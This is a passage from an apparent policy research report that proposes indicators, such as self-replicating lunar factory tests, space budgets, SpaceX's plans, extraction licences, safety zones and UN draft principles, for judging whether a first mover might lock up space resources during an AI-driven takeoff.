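A 100-tonne seed factory would have to double in mass just over 23 times to reach a billion tonnes, a 10-million-fold increase (log2(10,000,000) ≈ 23.3). That would take about 23 years if it doubled every year, or about 23 months if it doubled every month.

At 1.7 megawatts per 100 tonnes, a billion tonnes of industry based on the NASA design would draw about 17 trillion watts, not far below what humanity uses. It would cover some 113,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Bulgaria but only 0.3 percent of the Moon's surface. Its owner would have little need to trade with Earth.

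The same industry would look unimportant for most of its growth. It would take almost 17 doublings to reach 1 percent of humanity's power use, so if it doubled every year, governments could regard it as an expensive experiment for almost 17 years.

Growth may not stay smooth for that long. The owner might run short of a rare element or good sites, or parts might take too long to cross the growing factory. The NASA participants noted that units packed side by side on flat ground eventually block each other, and then only those at the edge can expand. They thought better transport inside the factory could prevent this.

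### What would count as a prototype

The summer study proposed four phases of tests on Earth, with less help in each. In the first phase, a robot would build a duplicate from supplied parts, copy its own program into it and switch it on. The duplicate would then have to build another, which the participants called the fertility test. In the second phase, the robots would also have to make useful products. In the third, they would receive only bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make their own parts and the machines that make those parts. In the last phase, they would receive only soil and ore. According to Freitas and Merkle, NASA's new leadership declined to fund such a program after the administrator who had championed it left in 1981.

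Industry has made some progress toward the first phase for its own reasons. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robots to help assemble robots for decades, and factories around the world have installed more than half a million industrial robots a year since 2021. These figures are weak evidence of closure, because robot makers buy chips and many other parts, and a company can double its output by doubling its staff and its orders for parts. In a NASA project called ARMADAS, three robots worked for roughly 100 hours over several weeks to build a structure about a meter across from identical blocks. They needed little human help, but they did not build other robots.

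In a convincing first-phase test, a robot would build a working copy of itself from ordinary catalog parts, and the copy would then build another, with the hours of human help published. Those hours are the figure to watch. Turyshev calculates that 100 robots, each needing half an hour of human help a day, would take 50 operator-hours a day. At that rate, the 100,000 robots in the largest case considered by Metzger and colleagues would need more than 6,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At five minutes of help per robot a day, they would need about 1,000. A workforce of fixed size can manage an industry that keeps doubling only if the help each robot needs halves every time the number of robots doubles.

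The third phase corresponds to a machine shop that can copy most of its own tools, and progress there is patchier. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors, sensors or electronics. Ellery's laboratory has worked on the motors. The first plastic prototype had too much friction, and a metal version that moved by heating and cooling wires could turn only about once a second. By 2017 the group had working motors with printed cores and separately printed coils, though people still assembled them by hand. The group had not printed any electronics, but a circuit of two artificial neurons did steer a small rover around obstacles, a much simpler task than running a factory.

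Printing in orbit is at a similarly early stage. Turyshev reports that the European Space Agency retrieved its fourth sample from a 180-kilogram metal printer on the International Space Station in July 2026, and that a NASA machine for recycling plastic had trouble getting its material to bond. A factory would also have to inspect what it made. If 2 percent of parts have a dangerous flaw and inspection catches 99 percent of those, Turyshev puts the chance that a batch of 1,000 accepted parts contains at least one bad one at nearly 19 percent. A machine with thousands of parts, each capable of stopping it, needs far better inspection or a design that tolerates failures.

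The best test for the fourth phase would be a sealed vacuum chamber containing imitation lunar soil and a set of machines. If the machines produced another working set over several months without anyone opening the door, very little doubt would remain. Laboratories have completed separate steps in this process. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports turning imitation highland soil into aluminum wire for 3D printing. This usefully connects mining to manufacturing, since most work on lunar material stops at oxygen or water. Molten-salt reactors also leave metal behind, but as a mixture that needs refining before anyone could build a machine from it.

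A partial success in such a chamber would be informative if the team reported what share of the mass and what share of the part types the machines made themselves, how many hours of human help they needed, and how long the work took. Without the share of part types, a team could claim 95 percent closure by mass for a machine that was mostly frame.

### Plans and demonstrations

In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI presented Terafab, a chip factory planned for Austin, Texas. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that the factory is supposed to make enough chips each year to draw a trillion watts in total, about 50 times world production of AI chips at the time, and that about 80 percent of them would go into orbit. The long-term vision includes making solar panels and radiators on the Moon and launching AI satellites from there with an electromagnetic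 track. Ivliev describes these as publicly stated ambitions, not validated engineering outcomes.

If SpaceX and its partners carried out the plan, the Moon would supply the panels and radiators that make up much of a large satellite's mass, but the chips would still come from Texas. Closure by mass could be very high while the whole enterprise relied on one type of light cargo from one country. Other countries would have little leverage if the chip factory and the lunar factory had the same owner, but the American government would have a great deal.

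Expert forecasts have not been much more reliable than company plans. In 1979 NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, said that the technology for a self-replicating machine was available and that development "could be accomplished in a decade or so." Japan later considered a lunar station built entirely by robots, to be finished by 2024. In 2017 Ellery estimated that a working prototype similar to RepRap was six years away, but the aluminum wire of 2025 is only an ingredient for such a machine. An observer who had issued a warning after each of these forecasts would have little credibility left.

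The forecasts failed when robots could do very little without detailed instructions, so their record is weaker evidence about a world with transformative AI. Metzger and colleagues assumed that robots would learn from simple rewards by about 2030 and reason like humans by 2050, and needed only the first to complete their lunar industry. AI that arrives sooner would remove one obstacle, but the industry would still need a way to make parts such as bearings.

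### How much warning a working seed would give

Rockets and oxygen plants have many uses, so a country may build them without intending to mine an asteroid. A demonstration that machines can make more of themselves from soil is less likely than launch mass to raise a false alarm, because it has fewer innocent explanations. It also bears directly on whether a first mover could outgrow the others. But a complete demonstration comes after the hardest work is over. If the machines in the sealed chamber can copy themselves, the country only has to adapt them, launch them and wait.

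In a slow takeoff, changes in the cargo would be an earlier sign. In the plan proposed by Metzger and colleagues, Earth first sends whole machines, then boxes of electronics, then bare chips, and finally nothing. If each generation took two years, the industry would begin making its own chips about four years after its imports had shrunk to chips and a few other components, and would make everything about six years after that same point. A five-year negotiation that started when the cargo was mostly chips would end between those dates, after Earth had lost much of its leverage. It would be safer to start when shipments changed from whole machines to boxes of electronics, at least two years earlier. Customs declarations and launch manifests could show the change if somebody collected them.

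A slow takeoff would also give outsiders time to see the designs fail, and they could learn from each repair shipment which components the site could not make. Falling imports could mean that the site was making a larger share of its own components, or just that the owner had stopped expanding it, so observers would have to compare imports with the size of the factory.

In a fast takeoff, AI systems might design a seed factory within months and improve it in simulation before anyone built hardware. The first full demonstration could then be the seed itself. If the factory doubled in size every month, a five-year negotiation that began the day the seed landed would end far too late. If it doubled every year, the negotiators would finish in time, but the seed would by then have grown into a 3,200-tonne factory whose owner had a strong interest in the outcome.

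Anyone who expects a fast takeoff would therefore have to act on partial tests on Earth. The most telling result would be a sharp fall in the human hours needed to build a robot, including hours at parts suppliers, since a robot maker could reduce its own staff by buying more from outside. Another would be a chip plant small enough to ship. It might look like an ordinary commercial product for hospitals or armies that wanted their own supply, but it would remove the need to import chips, the hardest import to replace in most of these designs. The absence of such a plant would be weaker evidence that takeoff was far off, because a country with a few hundred tonnes of stored chips could put off making its own until its factory was very large.

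## Government and company spending on industry beyond Earth

Somebody has to pay for a vacuum chamber, a lander or a chip plant before anyone can use it, so spending could give earlier warning than hardware does. Spending is also fairly easy to follow, because legislatures usually vote on budgets in public and listed companies have to publish accounts. But most space spending goes to satellites that serve customers on Earth, so an observer has to pick out the small part that pays for extraction or manufacturing beyond Earth.

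### A thousandth of the space economy

*The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026), an annual survey by the American nonprofit Space Foundation, puts the world's space economy at $686 billion in 2025.

| Category | 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial revenue | $544.3 billion | 79 percent |
| Government budgets | $141 billion | 21 percent |
| American part of those budgets | $78.3 billion | 11 percent |
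| Commercial lunar revenue | $364 million | 0.05 percent |
| In-space servicing, assembly and manufacturing | $304 million | 0.04 percent |

The last two rows, which are part of commercial revenue, add up to $668 million, just under a thousandth of the total. More than $400 billion came from satellite positioning services and ground equipment, including the navigation chips in phones and cars.

Even $668 million overstates the part relevant to space resources. The lunar figure is the total 2025 revenue of Intuitive Machines and Firefly plus a year's sales at the Japanese company ispace, although Firefly also sells rockets. The most mature business in the other category is extending the lives of communications satellites, which uses no material from space. Governments are the main customers for lunar landers, so adding lunar revenue to government budgets counts some dollars twice.

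Revenue from in-space servicing, assembly and manufacturing grew 43 percent in 2025. At that rate, it would take almost nine years to reach 1 percent of the 2025 space economy, though one year's growth is weak evidence of a trend.

Government totals are also misleading, but because they include defense spending. National security accounted for about $50 billion of American government space spending in 2025, nearly two-thirds of the total. It rose to $63 billion in the 2026 budget, and Space Foundation reports that the plan for 2027 would double it to more than $126 billion. If Congress agrees, government space spending will rise by several times NASA's budget, even if spending on space mining doesn't increase.

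Some military spending matters for enforcement. A 2025 law included $5.6 billion for satellites that would intercept missiles. A satellite that can hit a missile on its way up could probably also hit a rival's space rocket, and blocking launches this way is close to what Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse mean by hard lock-out. Observers should track spending on such weapons separately from spending on industry.

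### What governments have promised and what they have paid for

NASA announced its Moon base in March 2026, and Space Foundation puts the cost at $30 billion. A week later, the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by 23 percent for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Payload's *White House Requests $18.8B FY27 Budget for NASA*. But the House Science Committee noted that the same request raised exploration spending by 9 percent, to $8.51 billion. Exploration would have grown from about a third of NASA's budget to almost half, so the overall cut did not signal a retreat from the Moon.

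Legislators rejected the overall cut to NASA's budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved $24.4 billion for the agency in May. The Planetary Society's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* reports that exploration would get $1.14 billion more, a bigger increase than the White House had requested. A Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion in November, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026).

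By late November none of this was law. Smith reports in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026) that without a special exception NASA would have to keep Artemis spending at the 2026 level of $7.8 billion. The White House requested another $2 billion for the program in a stopgap bill, for items such as spacesuits, thrusters and habitats, but did not mention mining equipment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that a separate law had already given NASA some money in advance, so the annual bills understate what the agency can spend. Still, $30 billion is about three and a half years of the requested exploration budget, which also has to pay for rockets, capsules and crewed landers.

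| Program | Amount | Status | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon base | $30 billion | Announced; Congress votes money yearly | Crewed landing in 2028, then construction in stages |
| American lunar surface reactor | No sum in the order that set the goal | Presidential goal | Ready to launch by 2030 |
| China's lunar research station | No reliable public figure | State program | 2030s |
| Japan's Space Strategy Fund | ¥1 trillion (about $7 billion) | Ten-year program, partly paid out | No date for lunar industry |
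| India's Chandrayaan-4 sample return | About $250 million | Cabinet approved it in 2024 | About 2028 |
| United Arab Emirates' National Space Fund | $816 million | Announced in 2021 | No date for lunar industry |
| Luxembourg's space resources initiative | €200 million | Announced in 2016 | No date for lunar industry |

The surface reactor matters more to industry than its place in the budget suggests, because solar power fails during the lunar night. The goal of having one ready by 2030 comes from a December 2025 executive order, which cannot provide money. In 2025 NASA asked industry for a design of at least 100 kilowatts. At the efficiency of the oxygen reactor that NASA and Lunar Resources tested in Florida, 100 kilowatts would make about six tonnes of oxygen a year. A power reactor of that size would therefore be very weak evidence of large-scale extraction, though good evidence that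 a country meant to stay on the Moon.

This project is separate from Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a nuclear-powered spacecraft that NASA plans to send to Mars in late 2028. *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update*, a newsletter from the law firm Akin, puts the spacecraft's cost at $2.1 billion and lists planned spending for each year. Engineers may learn something from it about running reactors in space, but it will not supply power on the Moon.

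China's entry in the table is the least satisfactory. Space Foundation estimates that the country spent $19 billion on space in 2025, up 10 percent, but warns that close ties between its military and civil programs make any single program's cost hard to determine. Dollar totals also understate China's effort because engineers and factories cost less there. The lunar station's partners and missions are better evidence of commitment. Bolivia, Nicaragua and Venezuela joined the project in 2025, and Peru has a place on Chang'e-8 for a radio astronomy instrument.

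Adding up the amounts in the table would greatly exaggerate spending on industry beyond Earth, because most of the money in the smaller programs goes to other things. About $100 million of Japan's 2025 awards went to manufacturing technology in orbit, compared with $150 million for speeding up rocket production. The Emirati fund is meant to attract all kinds of space start-ups, and the budget of the country's space agency fell by 13 percent in 2025. India's sample return would bring back a few kilograms of rock. Luxembourg's initiative, the smallest in the table, is the only one devoted to space resources.

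### SpaceX's plans for the Moon

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Fortune (2026) had reported a target of around $75 billion, and Space Foundation valued the company at roughly $2 trillion afterwards. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to regulators, shows $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September. That equals more than six years of Artemis funding at the 2026 level, and the company can spend it without a vote in Congress.

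SpaceX's prospectus describes an industry much like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about. According to *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026), facilities on the Moon and Mars would produce fuel, construction materials and solar power, and asteroid mining might follow. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes the company's belief that a lunar presence "will enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth."

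The link between the Moon and AI is a mass driver, the electromagnetic track that would launch satellites from the lunar surface. Magnets push a carrier along the track until it reaches escape velocity, about 2.4 kilometers per second, then release the cargo. With no air to slow it down, the cargo needs no rocket to escape the Moon. The minimum energy is half the square of the speed for each kilogram, or about 0.8 kilowatt-hours, less than a hundredth of what the Florida reactor used to make a kilogram of oxygen. The track length is

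length = speed² ÷ (2 × acceleration).

At an acceleration of 100 times Earth's gravity, the track would have to be about three kilometers long. Delicate satellites might tolerate only a tenth of that acceleration, which would require a track about 29 kilometers long.

Ivliev reports a long-range vision of launching 500 to 1,000 terawatts of computing capacity a year in this way, which is at least 25 times the power humanity uses. If each satellite had the 120-kilowatt capacity of SpaceX's first data-center satellite, reaching the lower figure would take more than four billion satellites a year. If SpaceX achieved a small fraction of this, its owners and the United States government could have little economic reason to bargain with anyone.

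SpaceX has committed far less money than these numbers suggest. Its quarterly report opens with a list of plans that covers Starship, data centers and the Terafab chip project, but not the Moon. Musk described Terafab as a $25 billion factory, yet Electrek (2026) found that SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on "a general framework," with separate terms still to come for any specific project. SpaceX also warned investors that its lunar industry plans were at an early stage, relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. Such warnings protect a company from lawsuits, so they reveal little about what its managers expect. The Moon's absence from the company's published near-term plans is better evidence that SpaceX was not yet spending heavily on lunar factories.

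### Investment in mining start-ups

Asteroid mining has already had one investment boom. Two American companies, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, attracted much attention in the 2010s, and Luxembourg's government bought €12 million of shares in Planetary Resources. Planetary Resources ran short of money, and a blockchain firm acquired it in 2018. A maker of satellite thrusters bought Deep Space Industries soon afterwards. Neither company had mined anything, so treating their funding as a sign that the window for agreements was closing would have raised a false alarm.

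Today's space mining startups are still small. AstroForge, which hopes to extract platinum-group metals from asteroids, had raised about $55 million by 2024 and lost contact with its first deep-space probe in 2025. Interlune, which wants to collect helium-3 from lunar soil for uses such as cooling quantum computers, had raised $18 million by 2024. For comparison, private investors put more than $12 billion into space companies in 2025, according to the Space Foundation.

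Space companies raise money much more easily when their plans involve AI. Companies planning data centers in orbit had raised nearly $500 million in 2026 by the time of Space Foundation's midyear survey. One of them, Cowboy Space, had raised $50 million under its old name, Aetherflux, to collect solar power in space. After it switched to computing, it raised $275 million in a single round. Both businesses need sunlight in orbit, so investors' interest in AI probably explains the difference. Counting only companies that call themselves resource companies would therefore understate private investment in space resources.

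### Ranking commitments by how hard they are to reverse

Spending announced in a speech is weaker evidence than spending committed in a contract, so the table orders commitments from the easiest to abandon to the hardest.

| Commitment | Example | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or roadmap | SpaceX's mass driver | Silence |
| Budget request or framework agreement | The 2027 Artemis request; Terafab | A new request, or no further contracts |
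| Contract ceiling | Up to $10 billion for future NASA landers | Ordering less than the maximum |
| Appropriation | $7.8 billion for Artemis in 2026 | A vote, or a lower figure next year |
| Signed order for a mission | Firefly's $177 million lander for 2029 | Cancellation fees and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Installed plant and power supply | None yet | Abandoning equipment that already works |

Contract ceilings can be mistaken for committed spending. Foust reports that NASA's next lander program allows up to $10 billion in awards, but the agency has no obligation to spend it. The 15 missions already under contract in the current program are stronger evidence, because companies are building hardware for them.

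Contracts to buy space resources can be weaker commitments than they sound. In 2025 the United States Department of Energy agreed to buy three liters of lunar helium-3 from Interlune by April 2029. As a gas at ordinary pressure, that is about 0.4 grams. At ten parts per billion, a reasonable concentration for fairly rich lunar soil, Interlune would have to process at least 40 tonnes of soil to get it. Filling the order would test Interlune's ability to extract helium-3, but a buyer that pays on delivery loses very little if the seller fails.

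Heavy spending also does not guarantee that a program will survive. The United States spent about $9 billion on Constellation, an earlier plan to return to the Moon, before President Obama proposed canceling it in 2010. NASA has also canceled Gateway, a space station that would have orbited the Moon, and according to Akin it will use the station's power and propulsion unit for Space Reactor-1 Freedom. Hardware on Earth can be reused or stored, but moving a working plant from a lunar crater would be very expensive, and leaving it would mean losing its output.

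A simple calculation shows how this changes the owner's interests. If a new rule would shut a project down, the owner loses

stake = value of future output − cost still to pay.

Suppose a plant costs $10 billion to build and its output will be worth $12 billion. A ban would cost the owner $2 billion before construction, $7 billion when the plant is half built, and $12 billion once it is finished. The owner of the finished plant has six times as much to lose from a ban as before construction, even though the resource is no more valuable. This is the process behind Elvis and Milligan's worry about vested interests, and it suggests that observers should give installed equipment much more weight than announced budgets.

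### Whether spending closes the window or brings states to the table

The same stake can make an owner want rules. A company with a $12 billion plant at the lunar pole could lose it if a neighbor's landings sprayed it with dust or another country contested its right to the ice. Banks would also lend more cheaply against a title that other governments recognized. Heavy investment and serious negotiation can happen together, as they did during the seabed mining boom of the 1970s.

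Investment is likely to make owners more supportive of rules that protect existing sites, such as safety distances and a public register, and less supportive of rules that share revenue or reserve good sites for latecomers. Governments might therefore sign an agreement on space resources but lose the chance to agree on how to divide them. For anyone worried about a first mover taking most of the solar system, rules on division matter far more than rules that protect existing sites.

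The balance of spending between the United States and China also matters. If both countries had plants near the same crater, each could damage the other's, so both would gain from mutual restraint. If only one had a plant, it could hold the site by occupying it, without an agreement. The United States accounted for 57 percent of government space spending in 2025, about four times China's share, but those figures include satellites and weapons. A count of installed extraction equipment would be more relevant, but neither country has installed any yet.

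Rivalry with China also drives much of the spending. Foust reports that NASA's Isaacman said in September that "the latitude to execute on our strategy is based on China." The Republican majority's summary of the 2027 bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, likewise presents NASA's money as a way to win the race to the Moon. An agency that gets its budget by warning about a rival could lose funding if a deal eased the rivalry. But a limited agreement on resources would probably not threaten NASA's funding, because the two countries could still compete over who lands first.

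Early spending seems more likely to help negotiators than to hurt them. Governments have little reason to put diplomatic effort into lunar ice until someone commits money, but once someone installs a plant, its owner will resist sharing. Negotiators probably have the best chance of agreeing on sharing rules between the first large contracts and the first working plants, roughly where lunar programs stood at the end of 2026.

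### Budgets and AI investment in a takeoff

In a slow takeoff, public budgets would be a useful early warning. Firefly signed its $177 million contract in 2025 for a landing four years later. NASA plans to spend almost three-quarters of the money for Space Reactor-1 Freedom by September 2027, more than a year before launch. If lunar plants had similar lead times and then took a decade to become important, a five-year negotiation that began when the first large plant was ordered would finish in time.

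The main risk would be acting on promises that governments later drop. An observer could reduce this risk by ignoring announcements and waiting for signed orders for extraction plants and their power supplies. Waiting would shorten the warning time, but in a slow takeoff there would still be more than enough.

Spending also becomes a worse measure as prices fall. Space Foundation puts launch costs at $54,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and less than $3,000 on Falcon 9, so a billion dollars that once launched under 19 tonnes now launches more than 330. If robots cut the cost of building lunar machinery as much, a flat budget could hide rapid growth. It would be better to record the tonnes of equipment and kilowatts of power the money buys, alongside the dollars.

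In a fast takeoff, the annual budget is too slow to be a useful leading indicator. The White House published its 2027 request for NASA in April 2026, and Smith reports that the next stopgap funding bill might run until the end of March 2027. NASA could therefore wait a year for a decision on its request, and in that time an industry that doubles every three months would double four times.

Governments can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the United States Congress passed more than $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks. But if a government approved emergency money on that scale for lunar factories, its officials would already have recognized what was happening, so the vote would be a coincident indicator at best.

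AI companies would probably move first. They could see the abilities of their own unreleased systems before any legislature did, and their managers could redirect billions of dollars in days. Signs of such a move would include large orders for general-purpose robots, prepayment for cargo landings, and purchases of companies that make motors, bearings or power equipment. Ordinary spending on data centers would be much weaker evidence, since AI companies buy those anyway.

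Mergers could also be an indicator. SpaceX says in its *Form 10-Q* that it is evaluating a possible combination with Tesla, which is developing the Optimus humanoid robot. Electrek reports that one of the two types of chip planned for Terafab is for those robots and Tesla's cars. A merged company would have rockets, AI, robots and a planned chip factory, so it would no longer depend on many of the outside suppliers that could otherwise slow its expansion. The two companies' businesses on Earth also give them good commercial reasons to merge, so a merger alone would not show that they were preparing a lunar industry.

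Company accounts also show spending only after a delay. SpaceX reports only quarterly and does not have to list lunar spending separately. Blue Origin is privately owned, so it does not have to publish quarterly accounts.

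## Licences, occupied sites and the record of the seabed and Antarctica

A government can license a mine, or ask others to keep away from a site, before anyone has landed a machine there. These legal acts can therefore come before the contracts and plants that tie up substantial money. They are usually public, because a claim is of little use if others don't know about it. But they cost almost nothing, so a government can use them for publicity or to keep an option open.

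The acts most worth watching are a licence to extract, a declared safety zone (an area that others are asked to avoid), a base on one of the few good sites at the Moon's poles, and a state's departure from talks. Nobody can yet check how well these acts predict that the window for a space agreement is closing, but governments did similar things over the deep seabed and Antarctica, where the outcome is known.

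### Licenses to extract

In 2022, Japan issued the first license to extract and sell lunar material to the company ispace, under a 2021 law similar to the American one. ispace had agreed to sell NASA a small amount of lunar soil for $5,000, with ownership passing to NASA on the Moon. NASA wanted such purchases mainly to set a precedent that companies own what they collect. ispace's lander crashed in April 2023, so the sale never happened.

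The first extraction license covered only $5,000 worth of lunar dust, so it would have been a poor warning sign. A better indicator would take into account how much material a license covers, how long it lasts and, most importantly, whether it keeps competitors out. The American law of 2015 gives a company title to material it has already obtained, which leaves the rest of the deposit open to everyone. A license that reserved a whole ice field for one company would come much closer to ownership of part of the Moon.

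The number of national laws is a weaker signal. *Space Mining in Practice*, an analysis for the European Society of International Law (ESIL), says that investors want legal certainty before they commit large sums, which helps explain why governments have legislated so far ahead of any mining. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws* describes a new wave of such legislation, including Italy's space law of June 2025. Even so, the legal dispute continued at the 2025 session of COPUOS, where some states called national extraction laws incompatible with the Outer Space Treaty and others defended them, according to the National Space Society's report (NSS 2025).

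In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, the lawyer Brian Israel considers the American law more important as a sign of change in who makes space law than for its content. If he is right, the next step to look for is mutual recognition, in which several governments promise to respect one another's licenses. One country's exclusive license binds only the people and companies under its jurisdiction, but a license recognized by a dozen spacefaring countries would work much like a property right, even without a treaty. No such arrangement exists for the Moon, though the Artemis Accords have brought together the governments most likely to make one.

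Applications give earlier notice than licenses do. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to mine the Pacific seabed, applied to the American government in April 2025. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects an answer by mid-December 2026. The wait would be nearly 20 months, even though the administration wants to approve the application.

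### Safety zones and the Chang'e-7 claim

The Artemis Accords provide for safety zones around lunar operations. A signatory is supposed to announce the zone, base its size on the actual hazard, end it when the operation ends, and respect other countries' right of access. No government seems to have declared a safety zone on the Moon yet, and nobody has built a base there.

China's robotic lander Chang'e-7, whose launch has slipped to 2027 at the earliest, was heading for Shackleton crater, at the Moon's south pole. Only a few places in that region may be ideal for a base. According to Foust, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that this one mission "could have potentially denied access to some of the most interesting spots."

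The Outer Space Treaty gives this claim little support. Article I provides for "free access to all areas of celestial bodies," and Article II rules out acquiring a site by occupying it. Article XII opens stations and vehicles on the Moon to visitors from other treaty parties if they give reasonable notice and allow visits in return. China is a party to the treaty, so it could not lawfully have told NASA to stay away from Shackleton.

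Isaacman has a better case on practical grounds. In 1969 Apollo 12 landed about 160 meters from Surveyor 3, an older American probe, and dust thrown up by the landing pitted the probe's surface. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to show due regard for one another's activities and to consult before any activity that might cause harmful interference. If Chang'e-7 had been working on a ridge, China could reasonably have objected to anyone landing heavy cargo next to it. NASA would still have had free access in principle, but it might have had to land some distance away and drive to the ridge.

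How much one lander could block depends on the size of the zone around it. In 2011 NASA recommended that new landers stay at least two kilometers from the Apollo sites. Shackleton crater is about 21 kilometers across, so its rim is about 66 kilometers long, and a zone of that size centered on the rim would cover roughly four kilometers of it, or 6 percent. About 16 evenly spaced landers would cover the whole rim. But the places where solar panels would stay lit for most of the year are often only a few hundred meters wide, so a single zone could easily cover an entire site.

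Isaacman's claim therefore seems exaggerated but not baseless. Chang'e-7 might have made one excellent spot awkward for others to use for as long as it kept working. The same concern applies even more to NASA's planned base, which would need more room than a lander because of its regular cargo landings and would stay much longer. Isaacman has also said that NASA's freedom to carry out its strategy depends on the rivalry with China, which gives him an interest in describing China as a threat.

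The remark also suggests that the head of NASA expects the first arrival to gain something that nobody can have under the treaty. If Chinese officials think the same, both countries have a reason to hurry, whatever their legal positions. If Chang'e-7 lands, China's handling of the site will be an early test. China could publish the lander's location and invite others to coordinate, or it could ask them to keep a stated distance without consulting anyone. The second approach would in effect create a safety zone, even though China has not signed the Accords.

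Countries compete for these sites, and so do scientists and companies. Ünüvar (2025), in *Does International Space Law Permit the Prioritisation of Scientific Resource Activities*, notes that scientists and companies both want the ice at the south pole. A scientific station would be the least controversial way to occupy a good site, so an observer should count scientific equipment as well as mining equipment.

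### Signing up and walking out

On October 19, 2026, Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign the Artemis Accords (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino had joined shortly before (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). The Stimson Center counted 29 signatories in an earlier article on space governance.

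Growth like this could mean that the world is converging on the American reading of the law, or that one bloc is growing while the other stays outside, and the total alone doesn't show which. Signing requires little of a government, the Accords are not legally binding, and most signatories cannot reach the Moon. Countries that work with both sides are more informative. Thailand has signed the Accords and joined China's lunar station project, and Peru, another signatory, has an instrument on China's Chang'e-8. If Washington or Beijing began to make these countries choose, that would be a worse sign for an agreement than a year without new signatures.

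Saudi Arabia has already left a space resources treaty. It signed the Artemis Accords in 2022, gave notice in January 2023 that it would withdraw from the Moon Agreement, and left a year later. The agreement had only 18 parties, none of them a leading space power, so the withdrawal had little practical effect, but it shows that a country can move from one framework to another quickly. The Outer Space Treaty also allows withdrawal on a year's notice, so a formal exit would give other countries at most 12 months' warning.

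Nobody has walked out of the talks at COPUOS. In April 2026 its Legal Subcommittee endorsed the report of the working group on space resources without objection, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Attendance is a weak sign of commitment, though, because the committee decides by consensus, so a state that dislikes a text can keep attending and block it. The more likely warning would be a delegation that still attends but reopens points it had accepted, or sends more junior people.

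### The draft principles at COPUOS

UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the UN space office's page on the talks, sets out a work plan that ends in 2027. By then the group, which has existed since 2021, is supposed to finish a set of non-binding "initial recommended principles" for approval by COPUOS and possibly by the General Assembly. The five years assumed so far for a working agreement look optimistic if a non-binding text takes six.

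The newest version came out in September 2026. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes it as a consolidated draft by the group's chair, Steven Freeland, that selects, combines or removes earlier alternative wordings. The group met on September 24 for the first of six meetings planned before the Legal Subcommittee's session in April 2027. If each meeting lasts 90 minutes, the time scheduled for an online meeting the year before, the six will total only nine hours.

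An earlier draft, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (July 2025), separated ideas with broad support from those that states disputed. The supported ideas included a principle that mining must preserve free access to all areas of the Moon, the rule that Isaacman's remark calls into question. The disputed ones included a sentence, almost identical to one in the Artemis Accords, saying that extraction does not inherently amount to national appropriation. There was still no "common understanding" on this sentence in October 2025, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

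Safety zones were also contested. The July text bracketed wording still under discussion, leaving open whether a state would "establish" or "declare" a zone and whether it had to notify everyone else first. Benefit sharing appeared in an extra principle that one member had proposed but the group had not yet discussed in detail, and in a list of 15 topics that states might take up in a later revision.

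The definition of space resources may matter more than any of these. Bracketed words in the July draft would exclude satellite orbits and solar energy. The principles would then apply to a few tonnes of polar ice but not to a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, so they would not address MacAskill and Moorhouse's main worry. Sunlight is by far the largest resource at stake in the argument about AI. The exclusion is understandable, since a separate UN agency coordinates some orbits and radio frequencies, and negotiators already have difficulty agreeing on ice.

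| Disputed point in July 2025 | Change that would suggest converging positions | Change that would suggest hardening positions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether extraction is appropriation | An agreed sentence that allows extraction and sets limits on it | No sentence, and rival national statements instead |
| Safety zones | Prior notice, with limits on size and duration | A right to declare zones without notice |
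| Benefit sharing | A date for talks on it | Removal from the list of later topics |
| Sunlight and orbits | Inclusion, or a promise of separate talks | A firm exclusion |

Disputed clauses that stay settled through the meetings before April are a better sign of agreement than a text with fewer brackets. The chair can delete a bracket quickly, and the delegation that wanted it can ask for it back at the next meeting. Vague wording can also hide a disagreement. If the final text requires only that extraction comply with international law, the United States and Russia could both accept it without changing their positions.

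Some of the less disputed clauses would help anyone tracking the other signals. Under the July draft, states would tell the UN and the public where their resource activities are, what they involve and what results they have had. A proposed addition would require notice before the work starts. If states complied, observers would no longer have to infer the progress of a lunar mine from press releases. Refusing to report would also be a signal, even though the principles would not be binding.

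### The seabed

The deep Pacific floor is scattered with potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned that technology would soon let the most advanced countries take the seabed for themselves, and proposed making it the common heritage of mankind. MacAskill and Moorhouse now make a very similar argument about space, where the technology that concerns them is AI rather than mining ships.

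Over the next decade, events seemed to prove Pardo right. Several international groups of companies and a few governments spent hundreds of millions of dollars on surveys and test equipment. Nearly every legal and technical signal that this section proposes for the Moon appeared in seabed mining.

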